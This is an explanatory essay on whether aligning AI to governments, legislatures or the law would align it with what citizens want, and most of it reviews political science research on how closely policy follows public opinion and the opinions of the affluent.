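# Does Aligning AI to Governing Institutions Align It to the Governed?

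## What does it mean to align AI to a government?

AI alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend them to pursue. Most alignment research focuses on the goals of a single user or the company that trains the system. Some proposals would instead align AI to a public institution, such as an executive, a legislature, the courts, or the law as a whole. Institution-directed AI is an AI system whose goals or limits come from such an institution. These proposals are appealing because governments already settle disputes between people who want different things, and many governments, unlike AI companies, answer to voters. But whether such an AI would do what the governed want depends on how closely the institution follows their wishes. Political scientists have spent decades measuring this and disputing each other's measurements.

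Politicians and AI companies tend to promise "human control" of AI without specifying which humans. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for AI before the Liaison Committee, which questions prime ministers on behalf of the House of Commons. The first was that "AI does what we want". In the transcript that Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham explains "we" only when he discusses the second principle, transparency, where it means "Governments and the public", as if the two were one party. He was more specific in the accompanying press release, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), saying that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". This specifies who should shape AI, but it assumes without argument that elected governments serve the public.

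Eleven days earlier Xi Jinping had told Donald Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement can be kept in full while the public has no say, because an officer carrying out a ruling party's orders is a human. Burnham and Xi used nearly the same words, though British voters, unlike Chinese citizens, can remove their government. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote of "humanity's control over its own future" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*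 (2026), and at least treated the national and human perspectives on AI as separate.

The public controls an AI through a government only if the AI follows the government and the government follows the public. Engineers work on the first condition through training, testing and monitoring. Elections, parties, lobbying and much else determine whether the second holds. Suppose two countries' finance ministries install the same AI system, and it carries out every instruction perfectly. One ministry sets pensions roughly where most voters want them, while the other sets them to please a few donors. Every test of the AI's obedience would give the same result in both countries. Improving an AI's obedience only makes it carry out a government's decisions more faithfully, whether or not those decisions reflect what the public wants. Arguments that start from the premise that societies' institutions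 are already fairly well aligned with people take the second condition for granted.

### Direct and social alignment

In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), the economist Anton Korinek and the researcher Avital Balwit distinguish between direct and social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how this affects others. It is socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a developer named Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. The system does so, but it also sharply increases political polarization, and Mark leaves it running. The system is therefore directly aligned with Mark but not socially aligned.

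In Korinek and Balwit's account, an operator can go wrong in working out the goal, conveying it to the system, or getting the system to turn it into the right actions. Social alignment involves all three problems, and the first is much harder because the goal has to come from a whole population. If the operator is a government, an AI that does exactly what ministers want is directly aligned, even if most citizens hate the result. To illustrate the idea that organizations have goals, Korinek and Balwit describe a government "as pursuing the safety and well-being of its citizens". If that were true of every government, aligning AI directly to a government would achieve most of social alignment.

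Korinek and Balwit describe an ideal case in which aligning AI to its operator also aligns it to society. They assume that society has a complete ranking of all the relevant choices, and that society itself builds, operates and fully controls the AI. Alternatively, a perfect altruist could operate it on everyone's behalf. But they warn that if the altruist misjudges what society wants, or society changes its mind, the altruist becomes a dictator, and that this risk is serious wherever no democratic process exists to correct the mistake. A well-meaning government faces much the same risk.

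The assumption of a complete ranking also fails, for reasons unrelated to AI. If three voters rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so majority preference gives no consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed this in 1785. Kenneth Arrow later proved that with three or more options, no voting rule that meets a few modest conditions can always avoid this problem unless it lets one person decide everything. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a partial ordering, in which a socially aligned AI must respect the choices on which nearly everyone agrees, such as saving lives, while society's preferences don't determine what it should do about the rest.

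What nearly everyone agrees on is a sensible minimum, but it leaves out most of what governments spend their time on, such as tax rates and immigration. Research on policy and public opinion therefore uses a weaker standard, usually the majority's view of one proposal at a time. Condorcet's circle cannot arise when each proposal is a separate yes-or-no question.

Social alignment is also broader than alignment with the governed, because an AI system can harm foreigners, who have no vote. Korinek and Balwit allow for social alignment at several scales, from a company's stakeholders to a nation's public to all of humanity. A government could do exactly what its voters want and still direct an AI against people in a neighboring country.

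### Executive, legislature, law or party

A government is made up of several bodies that often disagree. A 2022 forum post, *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, illustrates the problem with an AI that gives tactical advice to an American platoon. The Pentagon bought it, a lieutenant uses it, and the soldiers and nearby civilians are affected by its recommendations. One commenter suggested aligning the AI with the orders of "the relevant human authority", within the limits of human rights law, but most of the difficulty is in deciding which authority is relevant.

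If a legislature funds flood defences in a province the president dislikes, the president might order the AI that handles treasury payments to withhold the money. An AI that follows the executive would obey, while one that follows the law or the legislature would pay. If an election then brought in a majority opposed to the scheme, the AI that follows the legislature would stop paying, but the one that follows the law would continue until the legislature repealed the statute. In a one-party state, the AI might follow the party leadership, whatever the statute requires.

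The public influences each of these differently. Voters judge a president on hundreds of decisions at once. Statutes reflect the choices of past majorities, some of whose members are long dead. A ruling party without rivals does not have to win a contested election.

Of these options, scholars have developed alignment to the law most fully. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, propose that AI systems comply with the law that would apply to a human doing the same thing. They object that most current systems follow company-written policies or individual users' wishes. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) takes up an earlier proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors under which AI agents would refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the people giving the orders. Aligning AI to the law would therefore differ from aligning it to the executive,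 because a president's command would not be enough to make it act illegally.

Kolt and colleagues' argument depends on the second link, which they hedge. They say that legal rules are "ideally" the product of transparent and accountable processes, and that democratic publics choose the values that govern them "albeit indirectly". They mainly compare law with the rules that companies write for themselves, and there is a good case for preferring law to those rules even if it tracks public opinion loosely. They also present legal alignment as a lower bound, not a full solution. But they mostly defend the procedure for making laws, and a legislature can debate in the open, give its reasons, and still pass a law that most people oppose.

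Aligning an AI to the law also requires choosing whose law. It could be the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, or where the people it affects live. Choosing the developer's location could leave someone in Nairobi living under rules chosen by voters in California. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that AI agents may come to make and enforce law as well as obey it. The AI would then partly determine how the institution directs it.

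### Responsiveness and congruence

Whether policy follows the public can mean two different things, and a simple equation helps to keep them apart:

Policy = a + b × Preferences + error

Each proposal is one observation. Policy equals 1 if the government adopts the proposal and 0 otherwise. Preferences is the percentage of people in favour. The constant a fixes the height of the line, and the error term covers everything else that affects the outcome. The slope b is responsiveness, or how much the chance of adoption rises with each extra point of support. Congruence is how often policy matches what the group wants, whatever the cause.

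Here are four invented proposals, each with majority support, in three invented countries.

| Proposal | Support | Country A adopts? | Country B adopts? | Country C adopts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free school lunches | 55% | Yes | No | Yes |
| A new rail line | 60% | Yes | No | Yes |
| A cap on card fees | 65% | Yes | No | Yes |
| A ban on selling location data | 90% | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Congruence** | | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
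| **Responsiveness (b)** | | 0 | 0.031 | −0.031 |

Country A has perfect congruence and no responsiveness. Its ministers may never have looked at a poll and may just like all four ideas. In Country B, ten more points of support raise the estimated chance of adoption by about 31 percentage points, but the majority still loses three times out of four. Something like this happens where a proposal must overcome many obstacles and only overwhelming demand gets it adopted. Political scientists use "status quo bias" for the tendency of political systems to leave policy unchanged even when a majority wants change. Country C satisfies three majorities out of four, but more support lowers a proposal's estimated chance of adoption.

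For people living under institution-directed AI both numbers matter, for different reasons. High congruence means that the AI's present instructions suit them. High responsiveness suggests that the instructions would change if they changed their minds, and Country A offers no such assurance. It is only a suggestion, though, because a positive slope does not prove that the public moved the government. Leaders may have talked the public round first, or both may have reacted to the same recession. (Whether an institution ought to track preferences at all, as opposed to people's interests, say, is a separate dispute.)

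### The policy gap and the income gap

The policy gap is the distance between policy and what most of the public wants. The income gap is the difference in how well policy matches the preferences of richer and poorer people. Writers often confuse the two, usually when they find that the rich get their way more often and conclude that the government ignores the majority.

A hypothetical example with ten proposals shows why that doesn't follow. Most rich people and most poor people favour the first eight. Most poor people and most of the public favour the other two, but most rich people oppose them. One government passes four of the eight and one of the two. Rich and poor each get the outcome they want on five proposals, so there is no income gap, but the majority of the public also gets what it wants only half the time. Another government passes all eight and neither of the other two. The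 rich get what they want on all ten proposals and the poor on eight, so there is an income gap, but the poor and the majority of the public each get what they want on three more proposals than under the first government.

In this example, the income gap can arise only on the two proposals where the groups disagree. The preference gap is the difference between two groups' levels of support for the same proposal. When it is small, even a government that listened only to the rich would give the poor much of what they want. Most of these studies cover the affluent, meaning people near the 90th income percentile or in the top fifth, rather than the very rich, because ordinary surveys reach too few of the very rich to support conclusions about them.

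### Measuring opinion and coding adoption

To measure Preferences, researchers usually collect old survey questions that asked a national sample whether they favoured or opposed a specific policy change. They record the share in favour, often after dropping people who had no opinion. Surveys tend to ask about income in broad brackets that change over the years, so researchers estimate support at fixed points in the income distribution, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

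To measure Policy, coders check legislation, official records and news reports to see whether the government made the change within a set period, often four years after the survey. They need rules for what counts in unclear cases, such as when a survey asked about raising the minimum wage by two dollars and the legislature raised it by one.

Each step affects the answer. Support for a tax cut can fall when the question mentions the services that would be lost. The data exclude proposals that no pollster asked about, which may include the obscure provisions that matter most to lobbyists. Doing nothing also counts as an outcome, so if the public opposes six proposals out of ten and the government adopts none of them, congruence is 60%, a respectable score for a government that did nothing. It therefore helps to measure separately how often governments adopt the changes most people favour and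 how often they adopt the ones most people oppose.

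## Does public policy follow public opinion at all?

Policy tends to move in the same direction as public opinion (responsiveness), but it matches what most people want on only about half of issues (congruence). Political scientists have found both repeatedly, mostly in the United States. The findings are compatible because policy can move toward what most people want without reaching it. Both findings combine the opinions of rich and poor.

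### Representatives and their districts

Warren Miller and Donald Stokes ran the first large test, published as *Constituency Influence in Congress* (1963). Around the 1958 election, they interviewed US House members and samples of their constituents in 116 districts, then compared the answers with how the members voted in Congress. The correlation between district opinion and members' votes was about 0.6 on civil rights, about 0.3 on social welfare, and close to zero on foreign affairs. A correlation of 1 means that two things rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Critics later pointed out that a typical district had only a dozen or so respondents. Samples that small measure district opinion imprecisely, which tends to make the correlations look weaker than they are.

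A correlation shows whether more liberal districts get more liberal votes, but not how often legislators side with the majority in their district. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka 2025) measures this directly using referendums. In 23 states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a referendum on a law that the legislature has just passed. The paper takes 33 laws challenged this way in 10 states and compares 4,192 legislators' votes with how each legislator's own district voted on the same law. Legislators agreed with their district's majority 66% of the time. The figure for all laws is probably higher, because each of these laws had opponents willing to gather signatures against it.

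When legislators' ideology conflicted with majority opinion in their district, they followed their ideology 72% of the time. Legislators in competitive seats matched district opinion no better than those in safe seats, and neither the prospect of re-election nor heavy media attention seemed to help. The match apparently comes mostly from voters electing people who already share their views. That works well until voters change their minds. Their legislators may then not follow, as in the hypothetical Country A, where ministers only happened to want what the public wanted.

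Even so, a legislature can represent the public better than its members represent their own districts. Robert Weissberg noted in 1978 that a liberal who misrepresents a conservative district may offset a conservative who misrepresents a liberal one. Researchers therefore have to look at policy itself to find out what the public as a whole gets.

### Opinion and policy over time

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) used survey questions that American pollsters had repeated in the same words between 1935 and 1979 to identify 357 significant shifts in opinion. They then checked how policy changed during each shift and shortly afterwards. Policy moved the same way as opinion in 43% of cases, the opposite way in 22%, and not at all in 33%. So when policy moved, it moved with the public about two times in three. The match was best for large, lasting shifts on issues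 that people cared about. Page and Shapiro called this "congruence", but they compared directions of change, which is closer to responsiveness. If support for a ban rises from 20% to 35% and the government tightens the rules, policy has moved with opinion, but most people may still dislike the result.

In *The Macro Polity* (2002), Robert Erikson, Michael MacKuen and James Stimson combined many series of survey questions into one number per year, the public's "mood", which measures whether Americans want more government or less. They measured policy with a running tally of major federal laws since the early 1950s, adding the liberal ones and subtracting the conservative ones. Liberal moods led to more liberal laws, partly because voters elected more Democrats and partly because sitting politicians saw the mood changing and adjusted before voters could replace them. Because mood combines many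 issues into one number, it can't show whether gun laws match what people think about guns.

In *Dynamic Democracy* (2022), Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw followed opinion and policy in the American states over more than eight decades. They found that policy does adapt to opinion, but slowly, with small yearly responses that become substantial only as they accumulate. This happened mostly because officials adapted. Caughey told MIT News that they "didn't find much evidence" that it worked through one party replacing the other.

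This seems at odds with Matsusaka's finding that legislators rarely yielded to their districts. The difference may be partly one of scale, since Matsusaka studied single votes, while Caughey and Warshaw studied the overall direction of a state's policy. A party can adapt by nominating more moderate candidates after a string of defeats, even if no individual legislator changes position. But the two accounts still differ on how much the fear of losing office matters, and nobody has settled the question.

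Europe shows a similar pattern. In *The Opinion–Policy Nexus in Europe and the Role of Political Institutions* (2019), Anne Rasmussen, Stefanie Reher and Dimiter Toshkov compared public support for 20 specific policies with the policies in force across 31 European democracies. Countries where more people favoured a policy were considerably more likely to have it. The electoral system and the division of powers made little difference. The study compares countries rather than tracking changes over time, so it is weaker evidence on whether opinion or policy came first.

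### The thermostat model

Christopher Wlezien proposed in 1995 that the public behaves like a thermostat, and developed the idea with Stuart Soroka in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010). In their model, people compare the amount of policy they have with the amount they want and call for more or less, much as a thermostat compares a room's temperature with its setting and adjusts the heat. The model is easiest to apply to public spending, because spending can be measured in units.

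The first equation describes how policy reacts to opinion:

Change in spending this year = k × Relative preference last year + other influences

The second describes how opinion reacts to policy:

Relative preference this year = Preferred spending this year − Actual spending this year

Relative preference is how much more (or, if negative, how much less) people want than they are getting. The number k measures how strongly the government responds. "Other influences" includes the party in power.

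Suppose a country spends £100 billion a year on health and its people want it to spend £120 billion. Each year the government closes half of the previous year's gap, so k is 0.5, and nothing else affects spending. In year 4 a recession makes people more careful with money, and they now want £105 billion.

| Year | Preferred spending (£bn) | Actual spending (£bn) | Relative preference (£bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
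| 1 | 120 | 100 | +20 |
| 2 | 120 | 110 | +10 |
| 3 | 120 | 115 | +5 |
| 4 | 105 | 117.5 | −12.5 |
| 5 | 105 | 111.25 | −6.25 |

Between years 1 and 3 the demand for more spending falls from £20 billion to £5 billion, although people want the same amount of health care as before. A journalist who saw only the polls might report that the country was turning against health spending, when demand had fallen because the government was supplying more of it. The government responds to the public every year, but its spending never matches what the public wants. In year 4 it raises spending again and overshoots, because it is still responding to the demand from year 3.

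The second equation matters as much as the first, because people who pay no attention to policy can't tell a government when to stop. If they never noticed the increases, they would keep asking for another £20 billion and the government would keep adding £10 billion a year. By year 4 it would be spending £130 billion.

Real surveys ask people whether the government spends too little, too much or about the right amount, rather than asking for a figure in pounds. Researchers subtract the share who say "too much" from the share who say "too little". They then test whether this balance predicts later budgets, and whether it falls when spending rises. Soroka and Wlezien found both patterns in the United States, Britain and Canada, mainly in large and visible areas such as defence and health. Both are weak in areas that few people follow. k also isn't fixed. *Responsiveness, If You Can Afford It*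 (Ezrow, Hellwig and Fenzl, 2019) argues that responding to voters is easy for a government when the economy is growing strongly and much harder in bad times.

### Why policy matches the majority only about half the time

*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared state policy with majority opinion on 39 specific policies, from abortion to law enforcement. National polls reach too few people in small states to measure opinion there directly, so the paper estimated how support varied with demographic traits and home state, then weighted the results by each state's census population. It found "a great deal of responsiveness", in the words of an LSE blog post on the work, yet policy matched the majority in only about half the cases. Matsusaka (2010) had examined 10 high-profile issues in all 50 states and found a match 59% of the time, nine percentage points better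 than choosing policies at random. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* (2018) confirmed the deficit with newer data, though it found some improvement on seven health and immigration issues. States were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was large.

Public opinion can strongly influence policy while the majority still loses half the time, if proposals need much more than majority support to be adopted. For example, the hypothetical Country B adopted only the most popular of four proposals, though all four had majority support.

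*Collective Representation in Congress* (Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki, 2025) used a survey that has asked tens of thousands of Americans in most years about specific bills then before Congress. Across 103 important issues from 2006 to 2022, Congress did what the majority wanted on 55%. An AI that faithfully took its direction from Congress would have followed majority opinion on the same 55% of issues.

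The 55% needs a baseline. Most people supported 71% of the proposals, and Congress passed 49%. If it had passed the same number by lottery, it would have matched the majority about half the time anyway. The figures can also be read as responsiveness: Congress passed roughly 54% of the popular proposals and 40% of the unpopular ones. Majority support helped, but not by much. (Using different data and methods, Peter Enns estimated in 2026 that Congress responds to the general public at least as strongly as to organized interest groups, according to Strength In Numbers.)

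The House followed public opinion more often than the Senate. Of 69 popular bills that needed approval from both chambers, the House passed 60 and the Senate 37. Including the unpopular bills, the House agreed with majority opinion 77% of the time and the Senate 57%. The House figure makes that chamber look more responsive than it is, because the majority party's leaders choose which bills come up and have good reason to choose popular ones. But the same bills went to the Senate, and 22 of them passed the House and never got a Senate vote.

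Much of this comes from the filibuster. Ending debate on a bill so the Senate can vote on it usually takes 60 of the 100 senators, so the minority party can block most bills it dislikes. In 2019 and 2020 the House passed bills for background checks on gun buyers, negotiated drug prices and equal pay for men and women. More than 90% of Democratic voters and 80% of Republican voters supported them, but the Senate passed none of the three. When the Senate did pass popular bills that split the parties, it generally had 60 votes, a president willing to compromise, or a budget procedure that the filibuster can't block.

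Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki found less support for the more familiar complaint that the Senate gives small states as many seats as large ones. On most issues, opinion in small states doesn't differ enough to matter. In 2018, for instance, 53% of Americans opposed confirming Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court, and so did majorities in about 60% of states. The Senate confirmed him because some senators voted against opinion in their own states.

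Status quo bias also protects the majority from policies it opposes. Nine of the ten proposals that were both unpopular and divisive failed. Of the bills that passed both chambers, four in five had majority support. Congress looks quite majoritarian if judged only by the laws it passes, because most of its failures to follow majority opinion are popular bills that didn't pass. Making laws hard to pass is therefore good for the public if most people like existing policy, but bad if they want something new, such as rules for a technology that didn't exist when the old laws were written.

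### Who leads whom?

All of this could be less reassuring than it looks if governments first persuade people to support a policy and then "follow" their opinion. Page, Shapiro and Dempsey's *What Moves Public Opinion?* (1987) found that the content of television news accounted for a large share of the change in Americans' policy preferences between one survey and the next. News commentators and experts moved opinion strongly toward their own positions. Popular presidents tended to do the same, but unpopular ones didn't, and interest groups tended to move opinion away from theirs.

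Defenders of responsiveness have two main replies. The first is about timing. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, and Wlezien reports little evidence that coming changes in policy predict current changes in opinion, as they would if leaders were persuading the public in advance. The second is that, in the areas where the thermostat works, more spending produces demands for less, whereas it would produce demands for still more if enacting a policy won people over to it.

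These replies address the simplest version of the worry, in which leaders persuade the public, but not the case where a third party influences both. Suppose a group of wealthy donors pays for a year of advertising and lobbying for a bill. Voters come to support it in March, and legislators pass it in October, after it has gone through committees. Policy has followed opinion, as it would in a healthy democracy, but the donors have influenced both. People also take many of their opinions from prominent figures in groups they identify with, which gives anyone who can influence those figures a way to shift public opinion, and persuasive AI could offer another.

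It's hard to say how often this happens, but it can't be easy on every issue. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki note that few of the proposals in their survey became much more or less popular over the years, and that opinion on the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health reform, barely moved even after people began to receive its benefits. Stable opinions are harder to manufacture at short notice, although they may also have been shaped by outside influences. The statistical studies are decent evidence that governments respond to what people say they want, but much weaker evidence that people arrived at those wants independently.

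### What the polls leave out

Pollsters mostly ask about issues in the news. Paul Burstein drew a random sample of 60 non-spending bills from the 1989–90 Congress and found polling on only about one in five of the issues the bills addressed.

Scholars disagree about which way this skews the results, partly because they have different results in mind. The studies probably overstate responsiveness, because pollsters ask about the issues people care about, and governments respond more on those issues. But they may understate congruence, and Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki suspect that their own figure of 55% is too low. Pollsters don't ask whether to bring back Prohibition or abolish nutrition labels, because the public is content and Congress leaves the matter alone. Legislators also rarely sponsor proposals that nearly everyone would hate. Counting all these issues would raise the figure considerably.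 Both suspicions can be right, since policy can match public opinion on thousands of settled issues without having recently changed in response to it.

The exception is a set of issues that are obscure but contested, such as a clause in a tax bill worth a fortune to one industry. Narrow interests have their best chance of getting their way on these issues, and hardly any polls cover them. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki acknowledge that nobody knows how many such issues there are. Even a count wouldn't show how much they matter, because one such clause may matter more than a hundred issues like nutrition labels.

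The answers people do give are less precise than they look. Wlezien points out that someone who supports a $12 minimum wage may prefer $15, or $10. If the government adopts $12, that counts as a success in the data, whether or not people got the amount they wanted. Answers are even harder to interpret when a bill combines several provisions. In the survey behind the congressional study, only 12% of respondents supported every provision of the 2017 Republican tax bill, yet 56% preferred the whole package to existing law.

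### How much responsiveness is enough?

*A forum on representation and responsiveness in public policy* (Ryan 2026) introduces an exchange centered on Wlezien's essay *On Policy Responsiveness*. Wlezien was answering a pessimistic view, most prominent in Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels's *Democracy for Realists* (2016), that elections can't make governments responsive because voters know too little about policy and care too much about group loyalties.

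Wlezien accepts many of the pessimists' facts. For policy to follow the public, people must have preferences, notice roughly what the government is doing, and let it affect their votes. Officials must then read opinion correctly, have a reason to act on it, and be able to. Any of these steps can fail, and most of them often do. Legislators regularly misjudge what their own constituents think. Even when a law does reflect opinion, officials still have to carry it out, and most studies don't examine that step. Given all this, Wlezien finds it surprising that policy responds to opinion as much as it does. He limits this claim to the broad direction of policy on prominent issues. In the introduction, Ryan says Wlezien finds a surprising amount of "congruence", but Wlezien himself says that exact congruence remains hard to assess.

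Scudder and Grillos, a political theorist and an empirical political scientist, reply that whether it is surprising how closely policy follows opinion depends on the comparison. Voters and politicians who share some views will agree on some policies by accident, so zero is the wrong baseline. Nor should policy match opinion perfectly, because people disagree with one another and a majority may want to strip a minority of its rights. They propose comparing countries, periods and issues, and asking whether officials gave people's views a fair hearing, including the views the officials rejected.

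Comparing governments is the more useful suggestion, but the existing numbers don't allow much comparison. The 55% match in Congress and the 59% match in the states come from different issues and years. To say that one government follows its public more closely than another, researchers would have to put the same proposals to both publics and then watch what each government did. Scudder and Grillos note that little work has yet directly compared the United States with other countries in this way.

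## Where does the claim that only the affluent are heard come from?

The claim comes mainly from two American political scientists, Larry Bartels and Martin Gilens. In the 2000s they compared what the government did with the opinions of richer and poorer people separately. Both found that the government responded to people with high incomes but barely, if at all, to people with low incomes. In 2014 Gilens and Benjamin Page added interest groups to the analysis and concluded that average citizens had "little or no independent influence" on federal policy. If that is right, an AI that took its direction from Congress would tend to side with the affluent when they disagreed with everyone else.

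Earlier researchers knew that richer people vote more, contact officials more and give more money, but had rarely tested whether officials then paid more attention to them.

### Senators and their constituents

In *Economic Inequality and Political Representation*, Bartels (2005) compared US senators' votes from 1989 to 1994 with their constituents' views. Those views came from a survey of 9,253 adults, at least 150 in every state, after the 1988, 1990 and 1992 elections. Respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. For the senators, Bartels used a standard score that summarizes all their votes, from −1 for the most liberal senator to +1 for the most conservative.

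He then split the respondents by family income into a low group (under $20,000), a middle group ($20,000 to $40,000) and a high group (over $40,000), and estimated this equation:

Senator's score = a + (L × Low opinion) + (M × Middle opinion) + (H × High opinion) + (P × Party) + error

Each opinion term is the group's average conservatism multiplied by its share of the state's respondents. L, M and H are therefore weights per person, and they would be equal if senators gave every constituent the same weight. Bartels estimated L at −0.33, M at 2.66 and H at 4.15. So a person in the high group counted for about one and a half times as much as a person in the middle group, and a person in the low group had no detectable weight, because the estimate for L is too close to zero to distinguish from it.

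The equation predicts that a senator's score would move by 0.34 if middle-income opinion in the state shifted from that of Arkansas, the most conservative state in the survey, to that of Massachusetts, the most liberal. The same shift in high-income opinion would move the score by 0.39, even though the high-income group is smaller. Replacing a Democratic senator with a Republican would move it by almost a full point, so party mattered far more than the opinions of any income group. Republicans were also about twice as responsive as Democrats to high-income constituents. Bartels found no sign that senators of either party responded to low-income constituents.

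The gap between the high and middle groups was wider on some individual votes. When the Senate voted to raise the minimum wage in 1989, the opinions of the people most likely to earn it seemed to have no effect on how senators voted. However, Bartels measured their general conservatism, not their views on the minimum wage, and a low-paid worker who identifies as conservative may still support raising it. On four abortion votes the differences between groups were smaller, and on two of them the middle group's estimated weight was larger than the high group's, but the low group again had no detectable influence.

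Lower turnout among poorer people doesn't seem to explain the gap between the high and low groups. About 60% of the low group said they had voted, compared with over 80% of the high group. Bartels tested this explanation by adding constituents' opinions weighted by whether they voted, how much they knew about their senators, and how often they contacted them. Together these reduced the gap by only 24%. Of the three, only contact seemed to help explain the gap, and only a little.

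Campaign money may explain more, but the survey had no question about donations. Another survey from the period found that the top quarter of earners gave almost three quarters of the money. Bartels calculated that if senators listened only to donors, a typical affluent constituent would count about six times as much as a middle-income one. Most of the gaps he estimated were smaller, though the gaps on the minimum wage and one of the abortion votes were at least as large. Most senators are also affluent themselves, so they may simply have voted as affluent people tend to, without listening to their affluent constituents at all.

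Bartels developed this work into a chapter of his book *Unequal Democracy* (2008). The results for the House of Representatives were weaker. Hayes's *Responsiveness in an Era of Inequality* used a 2004 survey and Senate votes from 2001 to 2010, and again found that senators consistently responded to upper-income constituents.

### Gilens and 1,779 proposed policies

A senator can vote for a popular bill that never becomes law, so votes in one chamber don't fully show what policies people get. Gilens studied policy outcomes instead, first in the article *Inequality and Democratic Responsiveness* (2005) and then in the book *Affluence and Influence* (Gilens 2012). His main data cover 1,779 proposed changes in federal policy that pollsters asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each, he estimated support at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles and recorded whether the government adopted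 the change within four years.

He measured responsiveness rather than how often each group got its way, and used an example to explain why. Of 16 imaginary policies, the government adopts four, and Groups A and B each get the outcome they want on ten. The government adopts three of the eight policies Group A favours and one of the eight Group A opposes. It adopts one of the four Group B favours and three of the 12 Group B opposes, so a policy's chance of adoption is one in four whether or not Group B favours it. Group B gets its way as often as Group A only because it opposes most of the policies and the government adopts few of them.

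Gilens first analyzed all the real proposals, estimating a separate slope for each income group. He then analyzed only the proposals on which support at the 10th and 90th income percentiles differed by more than 10 percentage points.

| Proposals included | Slope at the 10th percentile | Slope at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Only those with a preference gap above 10 points | 0.02 | 0.46 |

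These slopes relate the odds of adoption to the odds of support, so they aren't in percentage points. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) When support rises from 50% to 80%, its odds rise from 1 to 4. With a slope of 0.49, this roughly doubles the odds that the government adopts the proposal. With a slope of 0.31, those odds rise by about half, and with a slope of 0.02, they hardly change.

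Inequality looks moderate in the first row, where policy follows both groups but follows the affluent more. Gilens looked further because the two groups' opinions were so similar. Across the proposals, support at the 90th percentile had a correlation of 0.84 with support at the 10th and 0.94 with support at the 50th. When opinions move together like this, it is difficult to separate their effects, a problem called collinearity. If Congress funds new airports because affluent people want them, and most poor people happen to like airports too, the data will show policy following the poor as well. A government that never considered what poor people wanted could therefore still produce a slope well above zero for them.

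Gilens restricted the data to proposals on which the poor and the affluent disagreed, so that neither group could get its way merely by agreeing with the other. The slope for the poor almost disappeared, and the slope for the affluent barely changed. He got a similar result for the middle class when its views differed from those of the affluent. A second technique for isolating each group's influence gave very similar results.

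He concluded that most of the apparent influence of poor and middle-income people was coincidental representation, meaning that they got what they wanted because the affluent wanted it too. This conclusion depends heavily on the second step. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) argues that this step created a statistical illusion.

The restriction removed a lot of data. In The Monkey Cage's *Economic Inequality and Political Power (Part 1 of 3)* (2012), Gilens wrote that income made little difference to opinion on about half the proposals, including most of those on defence, the environment, the war on drugs and family leave. Rich and poor even agreed on much of antipoverty policy, with both supporting job training, child care and stronger work requirements for people on welfare.

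When the affluent disagreed with people who earned less, they were usually more conservative on economic questions and more liberal on moral and religious ones. Gilens thought that equal influence across income groups would have produced a higher minimum wage and more progressive taxes, but also tighter restrictions on abortion.

In *Economic Inequality and Political Power (Part 2 of 3)* (Social Science Space, 2012), Gilens also reported that the inequality in influence shrank when a presidential election was near and when the two parties were evenly matched. But the middle class never matched the influence of the well-off during the period he studied, and the poor always had less influence than the middle class.

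### Adding interest groups

Gilens's two-step analysis left out lobbying. If affluent people tend to agree with business lobbies, they might look powerful only because the lobbies are. Gilens and Page addressed this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which uses the same 1,779 proposals to compare four theories of who determines policy:

- **Majoritarian electoral democracy:** average voters do, because politicians need their votes.
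- **Economic-elite domination:** people with a lot of income or wealth do.
- **Majoritarian pluralism:** organized groups do, and between them they represent the public fairly well.
- **Biased pluralism:** organized groups do, but business groups dominate.

To test them together, Gilens and Page needed a measure of what the organized groups wanted. They chose 43, combining the lobbies that *Fortune* magazine had ranked as the most powerful with ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. For each proposal they worked out which groups were for it and which against, counting a group with only a mild position as half, and calculated:

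Interest-group alignment = ln(groups in favour + 1) − ln(groups opposed + 1)

The natural logarithm, ln, makes each additional group on the same side matter less than the one before. If three groups favour a proposal and none oppose it, the alignment is about 1.4. If 13 favour it and ten oppose it, the alignment is about 0.2, although the difference is again three.

Gilens and Page used opinion at the 50th income percentile for average citizens and at the 90th for economic elites. Because the two are so similar, measurement errors could badly distort the results. Both figures for a proposal come from the same survey question, so wording that makes the proposal sound more attractive raises support at both percentiles and makes the groups look more alike than they are. Gilens and Page estimated these shared errors and corrected for them, which lowered the correlation between the two groups'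 opinions from 0.94 to 0.78. The correction left more real disagreement for the model to use and allowed them to keep all the proposals instead of only those with a large preference gap.

They first tested each influence alone, then all three together. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, so its coefficient is the estimated increase in the chance of adoption when the measure goes from its lowest value to its highest.

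| Whose preferences | Coefficient when tested alone | Coefficient when tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

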